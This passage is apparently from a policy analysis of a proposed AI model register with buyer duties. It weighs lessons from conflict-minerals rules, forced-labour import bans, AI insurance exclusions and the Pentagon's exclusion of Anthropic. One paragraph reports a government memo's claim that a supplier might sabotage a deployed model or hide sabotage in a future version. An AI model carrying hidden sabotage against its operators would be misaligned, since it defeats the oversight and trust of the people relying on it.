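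The timing made things worse. Manufacturers left Congo in 2011, the commission finished its rule in August 2012, and the Commerce Department didn't produce its list of the world's smelters until August 2014. For three years, manufacturers that wanted to buy responsibly from the country had no official list of smelters.

Small AI developers could lose customers in the same way even if they obeyed the law. Suppose a start-up sells a model for $20,000 a year, $6,000 less than a leading developer charges for similar work. The model isn't on the register because it is too small to need registering, but a buyer's lawyers would charge $8,000 to confirm this. The buyer would do better to choose the leading developer's registered model. On a $1 million contract that saved $300,000, the same legal bill would hardly matter. The duty would therefore drive away the start-up's smaller customers first,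 and those are often the only ones a new company has.

Foreign developers would be worse off, because their documents may be in another language and their customers may have nobody to sue. Many large companies would probably adopt a blanket policy of using only registered models. Unregistered developers would then sell at a discount to the remaining buyers, as the Congolese mines did.

The damage should be smaller than in Congo, because a developer can vouch for its own model in a letter, whereas a miner can't vouch for a whole region. A government could reduce the damage further by giving small models their "exempt" identifiers before the duty starts and by protecting buyers who hold a signed guaranty.

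### Whether violence fell

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) compared places in eastern Congo that the policy targeted with places it didn't, from 2004 to 2012. It found that looting of civilians increased, and that battles moved from areas with tin, tantalum and tungsten towards areas with gold.

They argue that an armed group living off a mine has some reason to keep the miners alive and working. When the mine stops earning money, the group robs villages or fights another group for a gold mine. Armed groups turn to gold because it is easy to smuggle and because most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule doesn't cover.

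Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 2,282 mines instead of 659. They estimated that, in areas with an average number of gold mines, the law had increased battles by 44 per cent, looting by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent, compared with the averages before the law.

GAO's analysis, which runs to the end of 2022, is a little less negative. It found no sign that the rule had reduced violence. It found that violence had spread among areas with gold mines, but found no such effect around the other minerals. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusions for the same period in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence*. They work for the federal government and much of their text matches GAO's, so the two shouldn't count as independent studies.

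The main evidence of a benefit comes from Baik and colleagues, who divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and followed them from 2010 to 2019. After the first reports were due in 2014, conflicts in the mining areas of the DRC and its neighbours fell by about 35 per cent relative to other areas. Within eastern Congo, they found less conflict where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, and weak evidence of more conflict where gold mines were common.

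Part of the disagreement is about when the law began to have an effect. Suppose an area had 100 violent incidents a year before 2010, 150 a year from 2011 to 2014 because buyers had left, and 110 a year from 2015 to 2019. A study that dates the law's effect from 2014 would find a fall of 27 per cent, while one that dates it from 2010 would find an average rise of 28 per cent. Rockmore and colleagues argue for 2010, because miners and manufacturers reacted as soon as Congress passed the law. They seem to be right, since the boycott was under way by 2011. But the later fall would still matter to anyone deciding whether to keep the rule.

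They also object that by 2018 a new local organisation was reporting more of Congo's violence, which made the later years look worse. But that would have made it harder for Baik and colleagues to find a fall in violence, so it doesn't explain their result.

Other evidence suggests tracing did some good at the mines it reached. A 2023 survey by the International Peace Information Service found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 55 per cent of small gold mines, compared with 35 per cent of small mines for the other three minerals. But UN investigators reported in December 2023 that the tracing system had collapsed in one part of North Kivu province. Canadian Mining Journal's *Conflict coltan from Congo linked to Sony, Microsoft, Nvidia supply chains* (2026) reports an investigation alleging that smuggled minerals tied to the rebel group M23 still reach large technology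 companies.

Experts told GAO that they wouldn't expect a disclosure rule to end a war with so many causes, including ethnic tension, corruption and interference by neighbouring countries. An AI register has the more modest purpose of getting developers to report to the government, but its designers should expect displacement too. If a duty on buyers made it harder to sell access to unregistered models, some developers might publish the weights instead, because a downloaded file is about as hard to trace as gold.

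### The ruling on compelled speech

The original rule made companies say publicly if their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The court reaffirmed its decision in 2015 after rehearing the case. Judge Raymond Randolph objected that the law interfered with free speech "by compelling an issuer to confess blood on its hands". The government can more easily make companies publish plain facts than moral judgements on themselves.

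The court left the rest of the rule in place, but the ruling still weakened it. In 2017 the commission's staff said they wouldn't recommend action against companies that skipped the due diligence and the report. According to the National Law Review, the acting chair reasoned that the due diligence existed to support statements that companies no longer had to make.

Many companies carried on regardless. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* attributes this to habit and to confusion about what the staff's announcement meant. Some companies told their advisers they did so because customers expected it. But the number of reports fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, partly because of mergers and perhaps partly because companies no longer feared punishment.

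The rule may not last much longer. In March 2026 a House committee sent the full House a bill to repeal it, and in June the committee asked the president by letter to end, revise or waive it.

The proposed AI register largely avoids this problem because developers would give technical facts to the government in confidence. A law that made a company announce on its website that it used "unregistered and potentially dangerous AI" would invite the same kind of lawsuit. The duty to check whether a model is registered should also have a stated purpose beyond supporting a public label. Otherwise, a court could strike down the label and leave officials with little reason to enforce the rest.

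### A rule with a ban behind it

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which American customs officers have enforced since June 2022, is an example of a law that makes a purchase unlawful. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on an official list, involves forced labour. This includes, for example, a solar panel assembled in Vietnam from Xinjiang silicon. Customs officers keep such goods out unless the importer proves otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence".

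An importer that answers "unable to determine" here has its goods held at the port. According to the Department of Homeland Security's August 2025 update, officers had examined more than 16,700 shipments, worth nearly $3.7 billion, and refused more than 10,000 of them. This is far more forceful than anything the conflict-minerals rule produced, but the figures don't show how many tainted goods got through.

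Some manufacturers also adapted by splitting their supply chains. In *Over-Exposed* (2023), Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy of Sheffield Hallam University found that some large solar companies made panels without Xinjiang materials for the United States but kept using those materials in panels for other countries. Fewer panels sold in the United States contained those materials, but it is much less clear that fewer people were forced to work.

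AI developers could do the same by registering one model for countries with a buyer duty and selling an unregistered one elsewhere. The duty would still succeed for a country that mainly wants to know what its own businesses are using, but it would fail to protect against dangers that can cross borders, such as cyberattacks.

A legislature could also copy the presumption. An unregistered model that performed about as well as registered ones would be presumed unlawful until its seller proved that it was below the thresholds. That would give evasive sellers a reason to disclose their training figures, but it would also put the burden of proof on honest small developers whose models performed well. A one-page declaration could serve as proof unless officials had grounds for suspicion. But since downloads don't pass through customs, officials would have to find the unregistered models themselves.

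## Could insurers enforce registration?

Customs officers can't inspect a download, and few officials will look inside a company's software. But insurers ask businesses about their operations before covering them, and investigate when something goes wrong. If insurers refused to pay for accidents caused by unregistered models, companies would have a reason to check the register. This works only if insurers cover accidents caused by registered models, however, and many American insurers are preparing to stop covering AI accidents.

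### What an insurer can do

A company that won't bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Insurers have several ways of countering it. An insurer that wanted its customers to use only registered models could:

- refuse to cover a company that uses an unregistered one;
- charge that company more;
- make checking the register a condition of the policy;
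- exclude losses that unregistered models cause, while covering everything else;
- refuse a claim, or cancel the policy, if the company lied about its models when it applied.

A strict condition can be much harsher than an exclusion, because a company that forgot to check the register might lose its cover even for a warehouse fire unrelated to AI.

Insurers can save money by checking for lies only after an accident. In an article published by the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain that insurers often accept the answers on an application and investigate only the customers who later claim. If 2 per cent of an insurer's 10,000 customers claimed each year, it would have to investigate 200 companies instead of all 10,000. The other companies might still tell the truth, because if they lied they could lose their cover when they needed it.

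### A clause and a claim

In plain words, an exclusion for unregistered models might read like this:

> We won't pay for a loss that an AI model caused if the law required the model to be on the national register and it wasn't there when you used it. We will still pay if you looked the model up before you first used it and every month after that, kept copies of the entry, and had no reason to think your supplier was running a different model.

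Insurers have written similar clauses before. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compares three early policies against computer attacks. All three policies excluded losses that resulted from a failure to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade security.

Suppose a scaffolding rental company uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The company named a registered model on its insurance application, but in March its IT contractor switched the chatbot to a cheaper, unregistered one. In June the chatbot tells a builder that a platform can hold 600 kilograms, when the limit is 300. The platform collapses and injures two workers, who win $1 million from the scaffolding company. Its policy covers up to $2 million, after the company has paid the first $50,000.

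The insurer would go through the claim in steps:

1. *Did a model cause the loss?* The chatbot's log contains the wrong answer, and the builder relied on it. If an employee had misread a chart, the exclusion wouldn't apply.
2. *Which model was it?* The contractor's bills show the switch in March.
3. *Did the law require that model to be registered?* Its developer has boasted of using 2 × 10^26 operations to train it, so yes.
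4. *Was it on the register in June?* No.
5. *Had the company kept checking?* It last looked in January, and only for the old model.

The insurer pays nothing and the company owes the full $1 million. If the company goes bankrupt, the injured workers may get very little, which is a serious drawback of enforcing a rule this way. A legislature could make the insurer pay the workers first and then recover the money from the company.

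If the company had checked every month and the supplier had secretly swapped the model, the insurer would pay $950,000 and could then sue the supplier in the company's place, but it might not recover much. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer similar terms. If the scaffolding company's supplier had a similar cap and charged $60,000 a year, the insurer could recover at most $60,000, unless a court set the cap aside because the supplier had lied.

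The third step is the weakest. American courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, and a developer that avoids the register is unlikely to volunteer its training figures. If the government gave small models "exempt" identifiers, the clause could exclude any model with neither a registered nor an exempt identifier, and the insurer would only have to show that the model had no entry.

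One advantage of the clause is that it doesn't depend on a seller. A company that downloaded an unregistered model for free would lose its cover too.

### Do insurers make businesses more careful?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than governments. An insurer learns from all its customers' claims, and once a customer has paid the premium, each avoided accident saves the insurer money. Competition also gives it a reason to find cheap precautions and share the savings. American car insurers, for example, often give a discount of about 20 per cent to owners who fit a device that helps the police trace a stolen car. Insurers that cover manufacturers already ask whether parts contain dangerous materials and whether the suppliers guarantee them. They could add a similar question about which AI model a product contains.

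Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that businesses become less careful when they buy insurance, and that insurers' checks mostly just undo some of this, so a business may end up no safer than if it had never been insured. To do better, an insurer would have to spend money finding out which precautions work, and its competitors could copy the findings for free. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds examples of insurers charging too little in order to win customers, and of insurers helping customers hide information from the courts, which reduces what the insurer pays without preventing any accidents.

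The evidence Trout collects is mixed. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer. Insurance against pollution seems to have reduced catastrophic accidents, such as leaks from waste tanks, but may have encouraged small, frequent ones. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers try hardest when a single loss could ruin them and when they have a few large customers.

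That suggests insurers may do little to enforce a duty on buyers, since most buyers would be small companies with standard policies. But checking whether a model is registered takes so little effort that an insurer might do it even for a bakery.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand insurance against computer attacks. Many people in government and industry hoped that insurers would work out which security measures were effective and offer discounts to companies that used them.

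The cyber insurance market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that it did little for security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, and most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that insurers avoided more intrusive checks for fear of losing customers to competitors. Insurers also didn't always learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been missing. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were so unprepared that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

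Supporters of cyber insurance share some of this disappointment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025), most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack rather than prevent one. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, calls cyber insurance a "potentially powerful, though still under-realised" way of governing risk.

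Multi-factor authentication asks users for something like a code from their phone as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it, but point out that a company may switch it on and forget to cover some older accounts.

Insurers therefore seem better at spreading a simple measure than at judging whether a company is secure. Registration is simple, since an insurer could verify an identifier in seconds without access to the customer's computers. The insurer couldn't see whether the customer used that model, but it could find out after an accident, as in the scaffolding case. The record of cyber insurance is thus a little more encouraging for enforcing registration than for making AI safer in general.

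### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid AI claims much like any others. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording most American insurers build on, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures somebody or damages their property.

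The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower forms. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to coverage for a company's products and finished work. The definition of generative AI in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, regardless of its size or whether its developer has registered it.

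Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. CSIS reports that W.R. Berkley's filing would bar cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company that had never used AI could lose its cover because the person suing it said that it had.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. But insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. A lawyer quoted in Insurance News predicts that the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication of how widely insurers mean to apply them.

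CSIS also reproduces a table that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are available, 9 are limited and 90 are excluded. Many exclusions are to be expected, because most kinds of loss belong in only one or two policies. Fire insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent disputes. If each of the 14 risks belonged in one or two policies, a market with no gaps would cover between 14 and 28 combinations, and the table lists 22 as available or limited.

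Insurance specialists disagree about how serious the exclusions are. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Abraham, who is sceptical of insurers as regulators, is less worried about AI coverage. CSIS cites his and Catherine Sharkey's argument that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks.

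### Why a blanket exclusion gives up the insurer's influence

The scaffolding claim would turn out differently under three kinds of policy:

| Policy | Registered model gave the wrong answer | Unregistered model gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Probably pays $950,000 | Probably pays $950,000 |
| Excludes unregistered models | Pays $950,000 | Pays nothing |
| Excludes all generative AI | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

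Registration affects a company's cover only under the policy that excludes unregistered models. Under a blanket exclusion, the company can't regain cover by choosing a registered model, so its insurer can't reward it for checking. Bearing its own losses gives the company a reason to choose an accurate model, but an unregistered model may be just as accurate. The company also has a reason to hide that AI was involved.

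### Who can still buy cover for AI

Some insurers are instead offering AI cover, though their policies are small. CSIS reports that the British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Armilla covers losses from AI errors up to $25 million per customer. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* finds that some British insurers are replacing implied cover with explicit wording, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

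Certification is closest to what a register would need. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, insures customers for up to $50 million if their AI agents are certified against its own standard, AIUC-1. Outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. This certification requires much more than the registration Hadfield proposes.

Munich Re also evaluates particular models, such as a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures. Under its policies, Munich Re and the customer agree on a level of accuracy, and Munich Re pays if the model falls below it.

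Other insurers ask less specific questions. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its use of AI before offering cover, but CSIS doesn't say whether they ask for the model's name. None of the policies CSIS describes depends on a government register. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, respondents said insurers collect little data on how customers use AI and sometimes can't tell whether a customer uses it at all.

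A buyer duty would mostly affect the companies that are hardest to insure. AXA XL's AI cover, launched in 2024, applies to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect how a customer built its own model, but not how OpenAI built ChatGPT.

### Who needs insurance?

Insurers have the most power over businesses that can't operate without insurance. In 2012, according to CSIS, Western governments cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers that carried its oil the insurance that most large oil ports require. Companies don't have to show proof of insurance before using a chatbot, but many business customers demand such proof from their suppliers and could ask whether the insurance covers AI.

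Even if the law required insurance, some businesses would go without it, as some American drivers do. Large technology companies can also insure themselves through subsidiaries, which are unlikely to refuse their parents' claims. A company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work unless companies can be held liable.

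### Does registration predict fewer losses?

An insurer has a commercial reason to prefer registered models only if they cost it less in claims. It may learn very little from disclosure alone. A developer could truthfully register a model that gives dangerous advice about scaffolding, and the insurer wouldn't see any test results in the entry because most of the register would be confidential.

Registration might still help insurers predict claims if careful developers were more likely to register. Suppose that 1 per cent of the companies using models from careful developers claim each year, compared with 3 per cent of those using models from careless ones. If only the careful developers register, customers with registered models claim a third as often as the others. But if a duty on buyers then pushes every developer to register, and half of the customers use each kind, the claim rate among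 customers with registered models rises to 2 per cent, and the insurer can no longer use registration to tell the two groups apart. If a few developers still held out, they might well be the worst, but the insurer would struggle to prove it. If 50 of its 10,000 customers used unregistered models, and even 6 per cent of those claimed each year, it would see only about three claims from them a year.

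A higher premium would also do little by itself. If the average claim is $200,000, a customer with a 2 per cent annual chance of claiming costs the insurer an average of $4,000 a year, and one with a 6 per cent chance costs $12,000. The fair surcharge is therefore $8,000 a year, which wouldn't deter a company that saves $200,000 a year with an unregistered model, as in the earlier example. The prospect of paying a $1 million claim without insurance is a stronger deterrent, at least for a company that it could bankrupt.

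A register's main purpose is to tell governments about models that might help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. If a criminal used such a model, the victims would be unlikely to sue a scaffolding company that used the same model to answer its customers. The company's insurer would lose nothing, and would have no commercial reason to care whether the model was registered.

Insurers might still ask about registration for two other reasons. First, if using an unregistered model were illegal, an injured person could cite the breach in court, and the company would be more likely to lose. The insurer would then face larger claims from unregistered models even if those models caused no more accidents than registered ones.

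The other reason is that many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose 3,000 of the insurer's 10,000 customers use one model, and a single defect causes a $200,000 loss at a tenth of them. The insurer would owe $60 million, compared with about $40 million in an ordinary year when 2 per cent of all its customers claim that amount. If it had asked every customer for the model's identifier, it could have spotted the concentration and limited its exposure. But a rule that steered customers towards a short list of registered models might also increase this concentration.

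Governments could make registration more useful to insurers by collecting reports of AI accidents and publishing the totals for each registered model, without revealing the developers' other disclosures. Although Schwarcz and Wolff have doubts about insurance, they think compulsory reporting could help both insurers and governments measure risks. Legislators should also bar insurance policies from covering a buyer's fines for using unregistered models, because such coverage would weaken the buyer's incentive to comply.

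## What happens when a government bars buyers from a model?

A government with a register could remove a model from it, making it unlawful for any business in the country to use that model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and counts it among the advantages of a duty on buyers. The government could act before an accident, while an insurer can refuse a claim only afterward. The nearest American cases are bans on particular suppliers: DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers, Huawei, and Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded in 2026.

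### Disclosure with the force of a licence

Getting on Hadfield's register takes only disclosure, but once a developer is there, its business depends on officials letting it stay.

The developer in the earlier examples sells $80 million a year to businesses and loses 50 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales. A one-month suspension would cost it about $3.3 million, nearly as much as the $4 million fine for not registering at all, and some customers would never come back. Suppose an official informally asks it to run a $200,000 safety test that no law requires, and it thinks refusing carries a one-in-ten chance of a month's suspension. Refusing would cost it about $330,000 on average, so it would run the test.

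Doctors and lawyers live with a similar threat, and Hadfield notes that their registers let the state withdraw a privilege from practitioners who break professional standards. But those standards are written down, and a doctor normally gets a hearing. The proposals for an AI register contain few such safeguards:

- *Grounds.* The 2023 commentary names false entries, and Hadfield only "significant enough risks".
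- *Notice and appeal.* Hadfield sets out neither a warning to the developer nor a way to challenge a suspension.
- *Time for customers to switch.* Hadfield provides none, since the purpose is a rapid halt. The six to twelve months in the 2024 design are a delay before the duty on users first begins.

Hadfield describes the register in a few pages and may have left these details for later. They mattered a great deal in the Anthropic case.

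### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

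Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a similar purpose but covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

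The legal ban was much narrower than Hegseth's post. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted in April that contractors could still use Claude in work for anyone except the Pentagon. Government lawyers conceded in a separate California case that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial dealings. According to the law firm article *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they also told that court section 3252 didn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

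### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over cases under the 2018 act. It won the California case on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first, and that it didn't fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252.

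Much of Lin's reasoning concerned the evidence. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo, written after the two social media posts, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested every new model and decided when to install it, so that risk was no reason to skip the notice. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

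The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority found the 2018 act does not require bad intent, so a supplier could be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Under the majority's rule, she argued, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA is a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, but it quotes both sides' reasoning at length.

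The majority also found no constitutional violation (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

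For now, then, contractors can't use Claude on the Pentagon work that the 2018 act covers, but they can use it elsewhere.

### How fast buyers stopped

Federal agencies reacted quickly. On the day of the President's post, the agency that runs shared government services suspended all Anthropic models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The nuclear regulator rejected a request to use Claude the next day, a Saturday. Treasury staff had lost access by the end of the following week. Lin counted eight agencies besides the Pentagon that had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within hours.

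These agencies answer to the President, unlike private companies. Their lawyers also described Claude as one of several optional models, so dropping it may have been easy. The Pentagon had built Claude into its systems and needed up to 180 days to stop using it, even though it had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic's lawyers presented this as a contradiction, but it needn't be one, because removing software in the middle of a war can be more dangerous than keeping it for a while. The delay does suggest that the customers who depend most on a model can't stop using it at once.

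### How far the effect spread

Many companies reacted to a ban that didn't apply to them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion, and defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on the company. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Law firms had warned clients to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

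A cautious lawyer has little to gain from telling a client that a ban probably doesn't apply to it. Even after the government had narrowed its position, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Doing so would resemble the decision of manufacturers who left Congo altogether rather than investigate their suppliers.

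The cost is harder to measure. Anthropic estimated in its own lawsuit that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that the dispute had won the company some favourable publicity. Nobody can check the forecast against events, because Lin blocked the measures in the Californian case on 26 March, 27 days after the posts.

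By April, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, the government had backed away from Hegseth's wider ban, and companies could do business with both Anthropic and the military. For a month, that ban, a sentence with no legal basis, had much of the effect of a de-registration.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The R1 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025. Within weeks, Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek's app from state employees' official devices, and Australia and Taiwan had barred it from government use. These governments mostly worried that the app would send data to China.

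Congress went further in the annual defence act of December 2025, ordering the Pentagon to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek, or by the hedge fund behind it, from its systems within 30 days. The act also covers some other developers linked to China and a few other countries, and it bars contractors from using such AI on Pentagon contracts. It allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

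There is little evidence on whether buyers comply with such bans. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon staff had used DeepSeek on their work computers for at least two days before the department blocked it. A network block can stop staff from visiting a website, but it can't show whether a contractor's programmers used a Chinese model, so the Pentagon would usually have to rely on what the contractor told it.

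A ban on an app leaves the model available. In 2025 Microsoft forbade its employees to use DeepSeek's app while offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers through its cloud service. The two policies were consistent, because a copy on Microsoft's computers need not send anything to China, but a customer who had only heard that "DeepSeek is banned" might not see the difference. Copies of a model under other names are even harder to detect.

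In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from Korean app stores. This stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek made changes.

Private companies in the United States are generally free to use Chinese models in their ordinary business. But a congressional investigation can push buyers away from a supplier without any ban, as Cursor's talk of phasing out Chinese models suggests.

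### Huawei and Section 889

The ban on Huawei equipment is closer to a true buyer duty. Section 889 of the 2018 defence act named five Chinese companies: the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. From August 2019 it barred federal agencies from buying their equipment. From August 2020 it also barred agencies from signing contracts with any company that used such equipment as a substantial or essential part of a system, even if that system had nothing to do with the government's work.

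A food company that sold meals to the army could therefore lose the contract because of the cameras in an unrelated warehouse. The law is nearly as broad as what Hegseth attempted, but Congress enacted it openly and gave companies two years to prepare. However, officials published the detailed rule for the second part only a month before it took effect.

| Measure | Who has to stop | Time allowed |
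|---|---|---|
| President's post about Claude | Federal agencies | None for most, six months for heavy users |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | The Pentagon, and contractors on its work | Up to 180 days |
| 2025 ban on DeepSeek's AI | The Pentagon, and contractors on its work | 30 days for the Pentagon's own systems |
| Section 889, second part | Any company that wants a federal contract | Two years |
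| Suspension from Hadfield's register | Every business | None stated |

Officials estimated that the second part of Section 889 would cost contractors more than $10 billion in its first year and more than $2 billion a year after that.

Two features of the law kept the burden down. It exempts services that connect to somebody else's network, such as roaming, and equipment that can't redirect or inspect users' data. It also requires a contractor to make only a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has, without commissioning an audit. An AI law could borrow this standard for models built into other products, but a company that keeps poor records would have little information to check.

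Agencies could also grant waivers for up to two years to contractors who explained their problem and planned to remove the equipment. Similar waivers would be sensible for businesses whose AI model is de-registered, although the government would need enough officials to read the applications.

Removal can take far longer than the law assumes. Under a related programme, Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small telephone companies replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. In late 2024 it added about $3 billion because the money had run out. Software is easier to replace than telephone equipment, but a company that has spent a year adapting its products to one model may still need months to test another.

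### Using the switch for other ends

Lin's main finding was that the government had used a security power to punish a critic. She based this partly on the government's own conduct. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, and some agencies had reportedly begun to deploy it. She thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

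The other view is that the Pentagon had a practical reason to worry. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders can't easily plan around software if its maker might object to how they use it. Thayer, a senior fellow at an institute close to the Trump administration, filed a brief on the government's side. But someone who thinks Hegseth's posts were vindictive could still accept that an army should be able to refuse a supplier's conditions.

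A register would give officials a stronger tool than the one they used against Anthropic. The Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, which courts traditionally give it wide freedom to do, whereas de-registration would stop private businesses such as bakeries and banks from buying a model. Judges would probably be more sceptical of this, since such businesses' use of AI has little to do with war. But de-registration would also do more harm while the courts reviewed it.

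A government could also use this power to help a domestic model by delaying a foreign one's return to the market, or to get a better price for itself by threatening suspension. Officials would seldom need to carry out the threat, so courts would seldom hear about it.

### Why a government might have to act first

Some dangers require a government to act before it holds a hearing. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model, and somebody discovers a way to take over any system it controls. Each day, attackers hit 1 per cent of the businesses they haven't yet hit, costing each an average of $200,000. On the first day, they hit 100 businesses, at a total cost of $20 million. By the end of a 30-day hearing, they would have hit about 2,600, at a total cost of about $520 million.

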